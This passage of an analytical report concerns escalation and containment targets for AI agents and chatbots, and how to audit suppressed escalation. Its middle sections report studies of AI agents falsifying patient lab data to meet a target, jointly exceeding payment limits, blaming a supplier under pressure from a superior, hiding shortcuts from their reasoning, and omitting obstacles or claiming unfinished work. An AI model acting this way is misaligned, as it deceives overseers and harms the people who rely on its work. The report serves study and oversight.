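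Customers who can't reach a person may complain, phone again or go to a regulator, which alerts the company to the problem. Mistakes in office work often prompt no such warning. If an AI agent pays an invoice twice, the supplier may say nothing, so the agent's own escalation may be the only early sign of the mistake.

### Why escalation is also a warning

Suppose an agent processes 10,000 invoices a month and escalates 1,000 of them. Of these, 300 have a real problem, such as a duplicate charge, and 700 are fine. Each escalation costs $6 in staff time. The manager sets a target of 95% touchless processing, so the agent may now escalate only 500 a month.

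If the agent can tell which invoices are harmless, it stops escalating 500 of them, and the firm saves $3,000 a month at no loss. If it can't tell and drops half of its escalations at random, the touchless rate and the saving are the same, but the firm also pays about 150 faulty invoices that nobody has looked at.

The firm may also take longer to discover new faults. Suppose a supplier changes the layout of its invoices and the agent starts to misread the totals. If the agent has a 10% probability of escalating each affected invoice, the chance that at least one of the first 20 reaches a person is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If a target lowers the probability to 2%, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. On average, staff would first see the problem at the 50th invoice instead of the 10th.

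When an AI agent escalates fewer cases, the firm has fewer human decisions to compare with the agent's, so it knows less about how often the agent is right. Staff also report fewer errors because they see fewer cases. A manager could take the drop in reported errors as proof that the agent needs less supervision and tighten the target again.

### Selection, causal and gaming effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once people use it to make decisions. Two come from selection, one from a mistake about cause and effect, and one from gaming.

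When a firm chooses between two bots by containment rate, a selection effect can lead it to pick the worse one. For example, one bot might solve 60% of customers' problems and lose another 10% of customers through silent abandonment, for a containment rate of 70%, while the other solves 55% and loses 20%, for a rate of 75%. When T-Tech chose between its own agents, its limit on critical errors guarded against this. The other selection effect appears at extreme values. Containment may track good service fairly well between 40% and 70% but not at 95%, where the extra contained contacts are mostly hard ones.

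A manager can make it harder for customers to reach a person without any bad intent. Good answers from a bot may lead to both few transfers and satisfied customers, so a manager who sees the two together may wrongly conclude that reducing transfers would satisfy customers of every product. If she then makes a bot that gives poor answers try three more times before each transfer, transfers will fall but the answers won't improve.

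Gaming a containment target requires someone whose interests differ from the firm's. An outsourcer that earns a bonus for containment could end every difficult chat by booking a call-back, which is logged as contained. Training can have a similar effect on an AI agent without anyone planning it. If the agent gets more reward for finishing a task than for reporting a problem, training favours behaviour that leaves problems unreported.

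Each effect needs a different remedy. The firm would find the better bot by comparing confirmed resolutions, and the well-meaning manager could work on the answers instead of the transfer rule. The outsourcer will probably continue until it is no longer paid to do so or somebody else controls the log.

### Agents that misjudge when to ask

An agent may fail to escalate even without a target, because it misjudges when it needs help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan or whether people would label a comment toxic. Each model saw a case and a hint about how often a simple rule was right for such cases. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers compared cases with different accuracy figures to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

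This implicit threshold ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. Model size did not explain the differences, and GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91% despite being in the same family as GPT-5-mini. A firm that switches models could therefore see its autonomy rate jump only because the new model acts alone at a higher risk of error.

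The researchers then told two of the models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. This worked best when the models also reasoned for longer. The share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87% for GPT-5-mini and from 62% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B.

Training worked better still. After training on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint and calculated the expected cost of acting, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in almost every case, even in film recommendation, which the training did not cover. Without the hint, its accuracy figures were made up and it chose correctly only about 84% of the time. An agent can learn the rule, but it still needs a reliable estimate of its own accuracy.

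Agents can also misjudge a task by failing to notice that information is missing. For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, obscured or contradicted three to five details in each. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but it answered only those about the altered details.

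With full information, four leading models of early 2026 completed 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide when to ask, they completed only 4% to 24%. In one category of failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway 45% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues score questions in a way that penalises pestering as well as silence. If P is the share of questions that concern a real gap and R is the share of gaps the agent asks about, the score is

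2 × P × R ÷ (P + R).

An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. This score is a better basis for a target than the number of escalations, because an agent that never asks cannot score well. But calculating it requires someone to know where the gaps are, which is easy in a benchmark and hard in an office.

In training, a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, received a reward of 0.3 for each question that uncovered a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

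Newer models do much better. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77%, apparently for tasks completed within three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 is now listed at 38%, up from 24% in April, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the best model scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same table.

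The software around a model also affects whether it asks for help. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that some coding tools strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started writing code. Adding instructions on when to ask and a new tool for asking raised the completion rate from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex and from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Telling the agent that it would fail if it didn't ask helped Codex greatly, while Claude Code gained more from a rule against guessing answers from existing code. An agent that rarely escalates may therefore be following its designer's rules, like a phone bot that turns back the first two requests for a person.

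### Agents working towards a target

A target puts the most pressure on an agent that has no permitted way to reach it. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, call this "agentic pressure". They distinguish it from reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a badly specified goal. Under agentic pressure, the goal and the rules may both be clear, but the agent has run out of time, money or working tools. In their preliminary test, agents planning trips met fewer of the requirements when the task took more than 50 steps or the tools returned errors.

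An AI agent that cannot finish a task can refuse it, or escalate it to a person and explain why. A target for fewer escalations penalises the agent for escalating in the cases where a person most needs to know about the problem.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of conflict in 40 simulated jobs, each with rules and a performance target. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The honest response is to invite those 30 and report the shortfall. MiniMax M2.7 treated the other 25 records as probable data-entry errors and replaced their lab results with invented ones that met the eligibility limit.

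In the updated results, a panel of AI models judged how often 12 models committed serious violations. The rates ranged from 0% of 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% of runs for Grok 4.20, and most of the models had rates of at least 25%. When the tested models later judged their own behaviour, seven of the 11 that had broken rules called at least 82% of their violations unethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain much of this.

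Li and colleagues worded each job in two ways, either ordering the agent to ensure the result or only describing the result that would count as success. Across the 473 pairs of completed runs, agents broke the rules in 34% of runs with the order and 29% without it. Both wordings included a target, so the experiment can't show how often the same agents would have broken the rules without one. But the target is the most likely reason for many of the violations, since falsifying a lab result serves no other purpose for an agent.

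The job description also made a large difference. Models manipulated data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal, although the work was almost the same. A firm should therefore test an agent in the role it will have.

### Breaking a limit without asking anyone

Agents can also break a rule together while each stays within its own authority. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a service department in which one customer contacts five agents in turn, asking each for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent can pay up to $20 without approval, but the staff handbook limits the total to $40 per customer per quarter. No software enforces the limit.

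Agents exceeded the limit in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those they made only payments that each agent could make without approval. In one run, the first three agents paid out a total of $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and the service-recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid another $15. A manager who looked only at how many payments needed approval would have seen nothing wrong.

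The agents had reasons not to check. Looking up earlier payments took six simulated minutes and asking the finance agent for approval took eight, while the time targets were six to ten minutes per case. Paying $10 to $15 or more also raised the customer's satisfaction score, and paying nothing lowered it.

Ma and colleagues increased the pressure in half of the runs by adding a stronger prompt, consequences on a performance dashboard and warnings from a manager. Individually permitted payments together broke the limit in 26 of 30 runs with the added pressure, compared with 21 of 30 without it. Agents under more pressure also checked payment histories less often. They were no faster, and the share of cases that met the time target stayed at 7.3%.

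This is evidence that pressure causes more breaches, but it does not show that a target caused all of them, because the mild version kept the time targets and the satisfaction score. Poor judgement clearly played a part too. In about two-thirds of the 48 runs, the agent that crossed the limit could see the earlier total, but only one of the 48 mentioned the limit. The figures do not show how often the pressure stopped an agent from sending a request to finance.

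Another experiment by Ma and colleagues comes closer to showing how pressure suppresses warnings. An agent had to write the official explanation of a payments outage after a colleague wrongly blamed an outside supplier. The company's records showed an internal cause, but opening them took time. When the colleague was a vice-president with power over the agent's staffing and appraisal, opening restricted records or publishing a correction also counted against the agent.

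Agents blamed the supplier in 20% of runs when the claim came from this vice-president and in 1.7% when it came from an intern. In the vice-president runs, they also opened more than a fifth fewer records and missed the fewest deadlines. Those runs took 36 minutes on average, compared with 43 or 44 for the others, so a manager who judged the agents by speed would have rated the worst investigations highest.

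In a follow-up with 48 runs, the title of vice-president alone did not increase errors. Power over the agent increased them by 25 percentage points, though with so few runs this could be chance. The researchers then required an independent check of the evidence before the report became official. The agent did not blame the supplier in any of 20 new runs, all with one model. The check helped because it did not depend on the agent to raise a concern.

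### Training that hides trouble

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes how training accidentally removed a warning sign. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model would have seemed better behaved to anyone reading its reasoning.

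The penalty applied to something people use to find problems, as a penalty on escalation would. An agent that loses reward every time it asks for help could learn either to solve more problems or to stop reporting them. Google's result makes the second outcome plausible, but it concerns written reasoning, not requests to a person.

OpenAI reports a related problem in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The comparison does not show what caused the omissions, so it is not evidence that targets cause them. To a manager, they resemble silent abandonment, because a report that leaves out the missing file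 looks like a completed task.

The experiments differ in how much they reveal about targets.

| Finding | What the researchers or developer changed | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, implicit thresholds | The model and the stated accuracy | Poor judgement, with no target |
| Trinh and colleagues, missing details | Whether agents had to ask for them | Poor judgement, with no target |
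| *HiL-Dynamics*, coding tools | The instructions and the means of asking | Suppression by design |
| Li and colleagues, simulated jobs | How firmly the prompt stated the target | Rule-breaking in pursuit of a target |
| Ma and colleagues, payment limit | The strength of the pressure | More breaches under more pressure |
| Ma and colleagues, outage report | Who made the false claim, and their power over the agent | Less checking when raising a problem has a cost |
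| Google, written reasoning | A penalty during training | Suppression of a warning by training |
| OpenAI, unmentioned obstacles | The model version | Missing warnings, cause unknown |

None of these studies compared an agent given a target for its escalation rate with the same agent without one. That would be the most direct test, and a firm could run it cheaply on old cases whose correct outcome it already knows.

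### Why escalating everything can be less safe

Removing the target and escalating every case isn't a good solution either, because people get tired. Turan models this with 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, C. After that, the chance of catching one at review number n is

1 − 0.02 × (n − C), with a minimum of 20%.

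If C is 25, the reviewer is catching half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review and only a fifth from the 65th onward. The table shows the escalation rate that lets the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the agent escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
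| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed that reviewers tire and did not measure this in real people, so the model has a best escalation rate below 100% because of that assumption. The assumption is sensible, since a person who has approved 300 harmless actions in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully. But even the safest rates in the table send most actions to people, so they offer little support for a target of 5%. They are also specific to this difficult set of actions.

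Deciding which escalations are unnecessary is also difficult. Turan had an AI model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87.

A firm can also reduce escalations by handing over only the cases where a person's better chance of success justifies the cost. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of failing in each of two cases, a handover costs $6 and a failure costs $24. Letting the agent continue costs $19.20 on average in either case. In the first case, a person would have a 90% chance of succeeding, so handing it over costs $6 + 0.1 × $24, or $8.40. In the second, perhaps because the customer wants a delivery date that nobody knows yet, a person would have only a 20% chance, the same as the agent. Handing it over costs $25.20, which is $6 more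 than letting the agent continue. An agent that escalates whenever it is likely to fail would hand over both cases.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, trained a system to predict whether a handover would help, instead of only whether the agent would fail. On 300 new tasks in a simulated household, it handed over 35% and the agent succeeded in 45%. With a system that relied on the risk of failure, 48% were handed over and the agent succeeded in 37%. The handovers went to a stronger AI model, so the figures may differ for handovers to people. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems. Still, the experiment shows that a falling escalation rate can reflect better judgement.

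Very low escalation rates also create problems for human oversight. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current AI agents wear down the abilities people need to supervise them. Frequent requests lead people to approve actions without reading them, while rare requests leave them out of practice and unfamiliar with what the agent has been doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this second problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the better a system works, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails.

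Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research and do not test their proposals, which include rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills in the underlying work. A firm whose agents escalate only two invoices a week could preserve those skills by having staff process some ordinary invoices from start to finish, since someone who hasn't handled an invoice for a year may not recognise an unusual one.

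## Auditing a target for suppressed escalation

Suppressed escalation occurs when customers who need or ask for a person do not reach one. An auditor cannot detect it from the containment rate, and a firm can improve almost any other single figure without helping any customers. The auditor therefore needs several checks, each of which catches cases the others miss.

| Check | What it catches | How a firm can game it |
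|---|---|---|
| Link repeat contacts across channels | Customers who left the bot and then phoned or wrote | Shorten the time window, or record the return as a new matter |
| Measure the request-honoured rate and the time to a person | Refusals, loops and queues that nobody answers | Recognise only a few ways of asking, or hide the option |
| Read a random sample of contained conversations | Wrong answers, and customers who needed a person but never asked | Choose the conversations, or use lenient readers |
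| Survey customers who left silently | People who gave up and did not come back | Survey only those who finished, or ask before they have tried the answer |
| Send test customers | Obstacles that the logs do not record | Recognise the testers and treat them better |
| Break results down by group | Harm to a minority that the average hides | Merge groups until the gaps disappear |
| Give a random group a direct route to a person | Problems that go unsolved because customers can't reach staff | Under-staff the direct route so that it looks useless |

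### What the records leave out

An auditor should work from the raw logs, but recalculating the firm's own figures is not enough, because those figures can leave out calls. The Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General confirmed the agency's published phone figures, but the published waiting times exclude about 25 million calls that ended without service in fiscal year 2025.

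*Call Centres* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2017) examined the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority. The agency reported that 87% to 90% of callers reached a worker or its automated system. The auditors counted all 53.5 million calls, including the 54% that the agency had blocked with a busy signal or a message to use the website or call back later. They also counted a call to the automated system as answered only if it lasted at least a minute. On that basis, the agency had answered 36% of calls.

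The auditors also found that 69% of callers who reached the automated system kept calling back until they got a worker. A log that treats each call separately could count their earlier calls as contained.

To run this check across channels, a firm has to match phone numbers, email addresses and account or order numbers. Before seeing any results, the auditor should set the time window and define what counts as the same matter. The audit should also state how many customers the firm could not match.

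The request-honoured rate misses customers who have no way to ask for a person. In 2024–25, the Canada Revenue Agency sent about 8.6 million of its 32.2 million calls to the automated system without offering a worker, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). An auditor should list every menu branch and web page that lacks that option and report how many customers reached them.

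### Reading 400 contained conversations

Suppose an auditor picks 400 of the 7,500 contained conversations in the earlier example at random and finds that 60 of those customers, or 15%, needed a person. If p is that share and n is the sample size, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The true share is therefore probably between 11.5% and 18.5%, which is about 860 to 1,390 customers a month. At five minutes each, reading 400 conversations takes about 33 hours. Halving the margin would mean reading 1,600.

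The margin of error covers only chance in which conversations were sampled, not mistakes by the readers. Readers need a clear rule, for example that a customer needed a person if the bot left the problem unsolved and a worker could have solved it. They also need the account records, since a customer may thank the bot for a wrong answer. Stoianov and colleagues report that reviewers at T-Tech had to pass an exam on examples with known answers before they could judge real conversations.

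A sample of 400 is too small to judge small groups. If it included 40 customers over 75, a result of 15% for them would have a margin of error of 11 points. The auditor should choose the groups in advance and read extra conversations from those most likely to have trouble.

### Wanting a person and needing one

Among the 7,500 contained customers, 1,000 had asked for a person and not reached one, so about 53 of them should appear in the sample of 400. They are not necessarily the people who needed one. The sample might divide like this:

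| | Needed a person | No sign of needing one |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a person | 25 | 28 |
| Did not ask | 35 | 312 |

The 28 might have had simple questions the bot could answer, but preferred to talk to someone. The 35 might have believed a wrong answer, or not known they could ask. About 80 of the 312 sessions are blank, so a reader has nothing to judge in them.

The request-honoured rate misses the 35, while a review of need alone misses the 28. A firm should count both, partly because a customer with a legal right to a person does not have to prove she needs one.

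A better bot may reduce the need for staff without reducing requests for them. T-Tech's new agent passed far fewer conversations to staff than the old bot did, but customers asked for a person just as often. Some customers would probably ask for a person no matter what the bot did.

### Surveys and test customers

Satisfaction surveys often leave out the customers an auditor most needs to hear from. The Social Security Administration (2026) says its automated system now handles nearly 40% of calls, but only callers who spoke to an employee could take its post-call survey. In that survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. The Canada Revenue Agency reported 77% satisfaction from surveys of less than 2% of answered calls, while complaints about its contact centres rose 145% in three years.

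The auditor should contact a random sample of customers who went silent, about a week later, and ask whether they still have the problem and whether they had wanted a person. Many will not reply. If 80 of 200 reply and 24 of them still have the problem, that is 30% of replies, but the share of all 200 who still have it could be anywhere from 12% to 72%. Phoning some of the 120 who did not reply would narrow that range more than emailing another 200 people.

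Test customers can reveal delays that don't show up in official averages. When Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff phoned the Social Security Administration in June 2025, many of their calls dropped, and they waited an average of an hour and 45 minutes for an employee. Nextgov reports that the agency's official average that month was 13.3 minutes, and that the inspector general put the wait for callers who stayed on hold at 64.5 minutes. The staff's figure was probably too high for the month as a whole, but it correctly indicated that the official average understated the wait.

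Test calls are better for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. When Canadian auditors phoned with general questions about individual taxes, 17% of the answers were accurate. In recordings of real calls, workers were accurate on 50% of general questions and 93% of questions about a caller's own account. About a fifth of real calls involved general questions, so overall accuracy on individual taxes was probably closer to 84%.

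The auditors also asked the agency's chatbot six questions. It got two right, while other public AI tools got five right. Six questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a good reason to run a larger test.

Testers should use ordinary accounts, call at different hours and ask for a person in different ways. If a bot turns back one request in ten, testers have a 96% chance of seeing it happen at least once in 30 conversations.

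### Giving 500 customers a direct route

The checks so far show that some customers went without help, but not how many would have got it from a person. The firm can estimate this with an experiment. Suppose it picks 500 of the month's 10,000 customers at random and offers to connect them to a person as soon as they open the chat. A week later, 18% of them still have their problem, compared with 27% of the other 9,500.

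The gap is 9 points, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 500 + 0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 9,500) = 0.035,

or about 3.5 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. If the direct route worked as well for everyone, it would solve about 855 more problems a month among the other 9,500 customers, with a range of roughly 520 to 1,190.

The auditor has to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. Those who accept it probably have harder problems, so looking only at them would make the direct route seem less useful than it is. Both groups also need the same follow-up. If following up all 9,500 is too expensive, the auditor could follow up a random 500 of them, though the margin of error would rise to about 5 points.

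The experiment can also show whether the target is too high. Suppose 250 of the 500 choose a person, when only 125 would normally have reached one. At $6 each, the extra 125 handovers cost $750. The direct route prevents about 45 failures, which at $24 each saves $1,080, more than the handovers cost. At the low end of the margin of error, it saves only $660, which is less than they cost. The firm can be fairly sure that the direct route helps customers, but would need a larger test to be sure that it saves money.

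A result from 500 customers may not hold for 10,000, because sending many more people to the same staff would lengthen the queue. The test group should therefore wait in the ordinary queue. A firm that wanted the test to fail could send the group to a short-staffed queue, so the auditor should check how long those customers waited.

### What sludge audits add

A sludge audit measures how much time and effort people must spend to get through a process. *Sludge Audits* (2022) argues that firms as well as public institutions should run these audits regularly, because friction can do far more harm than an organisation expects.

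The Australian state of New South Wales developed the best-known method. According to the NSW Government's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*, one part measures how long each step takes and what that time costs the customer and the government. The other uses a set of scales to rate how easy each step is. The OECD's *Spotting the sludge* explains that auditors begin by listing every action a person takes, from finding the service to getting a result. They also look for embarrassment, anxiety and other psychological burdens, and for steps that are harder for some groups.

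For a customer who was charged twice, the list might start with her search for a phone number and end with the refund reaching her account. It would include each question from the bot, each refusal and each time she had to repeat her details in between. An auditor should make a separate list for a customer who uses a screen reader or has no smartphone.

Sixteen teams from 14 countries tried the method in a programme that the OECD and New South Wales launched in 2023. A Brazilian team audited the recovery of locked government accounts, which draws more than 105 million requests a year. Automation handles 97% of them, leaving about three million, and the remaining barriers mainly affected the most vulnerable people. The team found that a notice near the end told people to wait 48 hours, which made many give up. The real wait was under 30 minutes, according to the OECD's *Reducing friction in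 public services*.

In New South Wales, clearer messages to applicants for building licences cut follow-up enquiries by 32%, and changes to a free-tree programme cut the time customers spent on it by 73%. The state's heritage agency raised the share of permits it issued on time from 40% in 2022 to its target of 90% in 2024. But its acting head says in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *System wide regulatory and customer transformation* that this "wasn't telling the full story", because delays, inconsistent processes and staff burnout remained. The agency's first sludge audit then led to a change that cut 41 hours from one process.

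These are the organisers' own accounts, mostly of their successes, and they rarely describe a comparison group. Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, criticises existing definitions of sludge and audit models as vague and hard to apply. Two auditors might disagree about whether a security question is sludge or a sensible precaution. A sludge audit is therefore most useful for finding where customers get stuck, while random samples and experiments are better for estimating how many do.

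### What to use instead of a containment target

A firm could set a target for confirmed resolution, which was 40% in the example. This rewards solving the customer's problem, but only if a problem that staff solve after a handover counts as much as one the bot solves. Otherwise each escalation still lowers the score. The bot can also repeatedly prompt customers to click "yes", so the auditor should ask a sample of them again a week later.

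A target range, rather than "as high as possible," removes the pressure to contain the last few difficult contacts. In the earlier example with 1,000 contacts, where 70% was the best rate, the range might be 65% to 75%. But a bot can stay within the range and still keep the wrong contacts. If it kept 200 of the hard contacts and handed over 200 easy ones, containment would still be 70%, but the total cost would rise from $3,360 to $5,520. The range also needs updating when the bot or the mix of contacts changes.

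With paired measures, the firm can raise containment only while a second measure stays within a limit, such as T-Tech's 5% limit on critical errors. An auditor should compare this limit with the upper end of the margin of error, which was 1.6% at T-Tech, rather than with the measured rate.

Pairing the target with a second measure fails if the second measure carries too little weight. At the Canada Revenue Agency, accurate and complete answers made up 9% of a phone worker's performance score, while call length and keeping to schedule made up 45%. A fixed limit is safer than a weighted score because it prevents a high score on one measure from making up for a poor result on the other.

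A floor on the share of requests honoured protects customers most directly. With a floor of 95%, at least 3,325 of the 3,500 customers who asked would reach a person, so containment could not exceed about 67%. But a firm can meet the floor by making it harder to ask for a person, and the floor does nothing for customers who need one but don't ask.

Finally, the firm could track containment but set no target for the people who run the bot or answer the phones. This removes their reason to block escalation, though needless transfers may increase. Senior managers can also bring the target back informally through budgets and promotions, and confidential interviews with staff are the best way to find out whether they have done so.

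For most firms, the safest choice is probably to judge the service on problems solved by either the bot or staff, with a minimum rate for honouring requests to reach a person and a limit on serious errors. They would then use containment only to plan staffing.

### Who should run the audit

Nobody who earns more when containment rises should run the audit. Many conversations end ambiguously, and someone with a bonus at stake has a reason to count them as solved. The same applies to a software supplier that charges per resolution.

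Test results can depend heavily on who does the testing. In 2016, the Canadian tax authority's main programme for checking its phone workers found that 6% of answers were wrong. The auditor general's staff made 255 calls in early 2017 and found that 29% were wrong. In the agency's own tests, a listener often sat beside the worker, or a colleague phoned in and the worker recognised the voice. Different questions may explain some of the gap, but an outside business group also found error rates of 24% and 31%.

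More checking by the same people is not a full solution. The Canada Revenue Agency had reviewed more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25 when the auditor general's staff rechecked a sample of 51 reviews. The agency had rated all the business-tax calls in the sample accurate and complete. The auditors agreed that 90% were accurate but found only half complete. The agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) accepts the auditors' findings but cites its more than 100,000 reviews as a reason for Canadians to feel reassured, although that number is reassuring only if the reviews catch errors.

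The auditor should draw the samples, choose the readers and report to the board or another department. The fee should not depend on the result. The team that runs the bot should explain how the system works and respond to the findings, but not be able to change them. A small firm could ask staff from another department to do the reading. New South Wales put staff from other parts of its heritage agency on each audit team. One of these staff members tried to nominate an item for the state's heritage register and found the process nearly impossible, despite working for the agency.

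### Auditing AI agents in other work

Most of these checks also work for AI agents that process invoices or write code. Instead of contained conversations, the auditor reviews tasks the agent finished without asking anyone. Reversed payments and reopened bugs replace repeat contacts, and invoices with planted errors replace test customers.

Suppose an agent processes 10,000 invoices a month and escalates 500. The auditor gives staff a random 200 of the other 9,500 without telling them what the agent decided, and the staff find four faulty ones. That is 2%, or about 190 faulty invoices a month, but with so few cases the true number could be from about 50 to 480. The firm should keep sending some invoices to staff every month to narrow that range and to notice when the error rate changes.

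An agent's own report that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test of four models on 50 programming tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, so a firm that counted submissions would have recorded an autonomy rate of 100%, but an outside check found that the model had solved the task in only 44% of trials.

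Jarmak also distinguishes a review that only records an objection from one that can stop the work. An auditor can test which kind a review is by having the reviewer reject a planted invoice and checking whether it is still paid.
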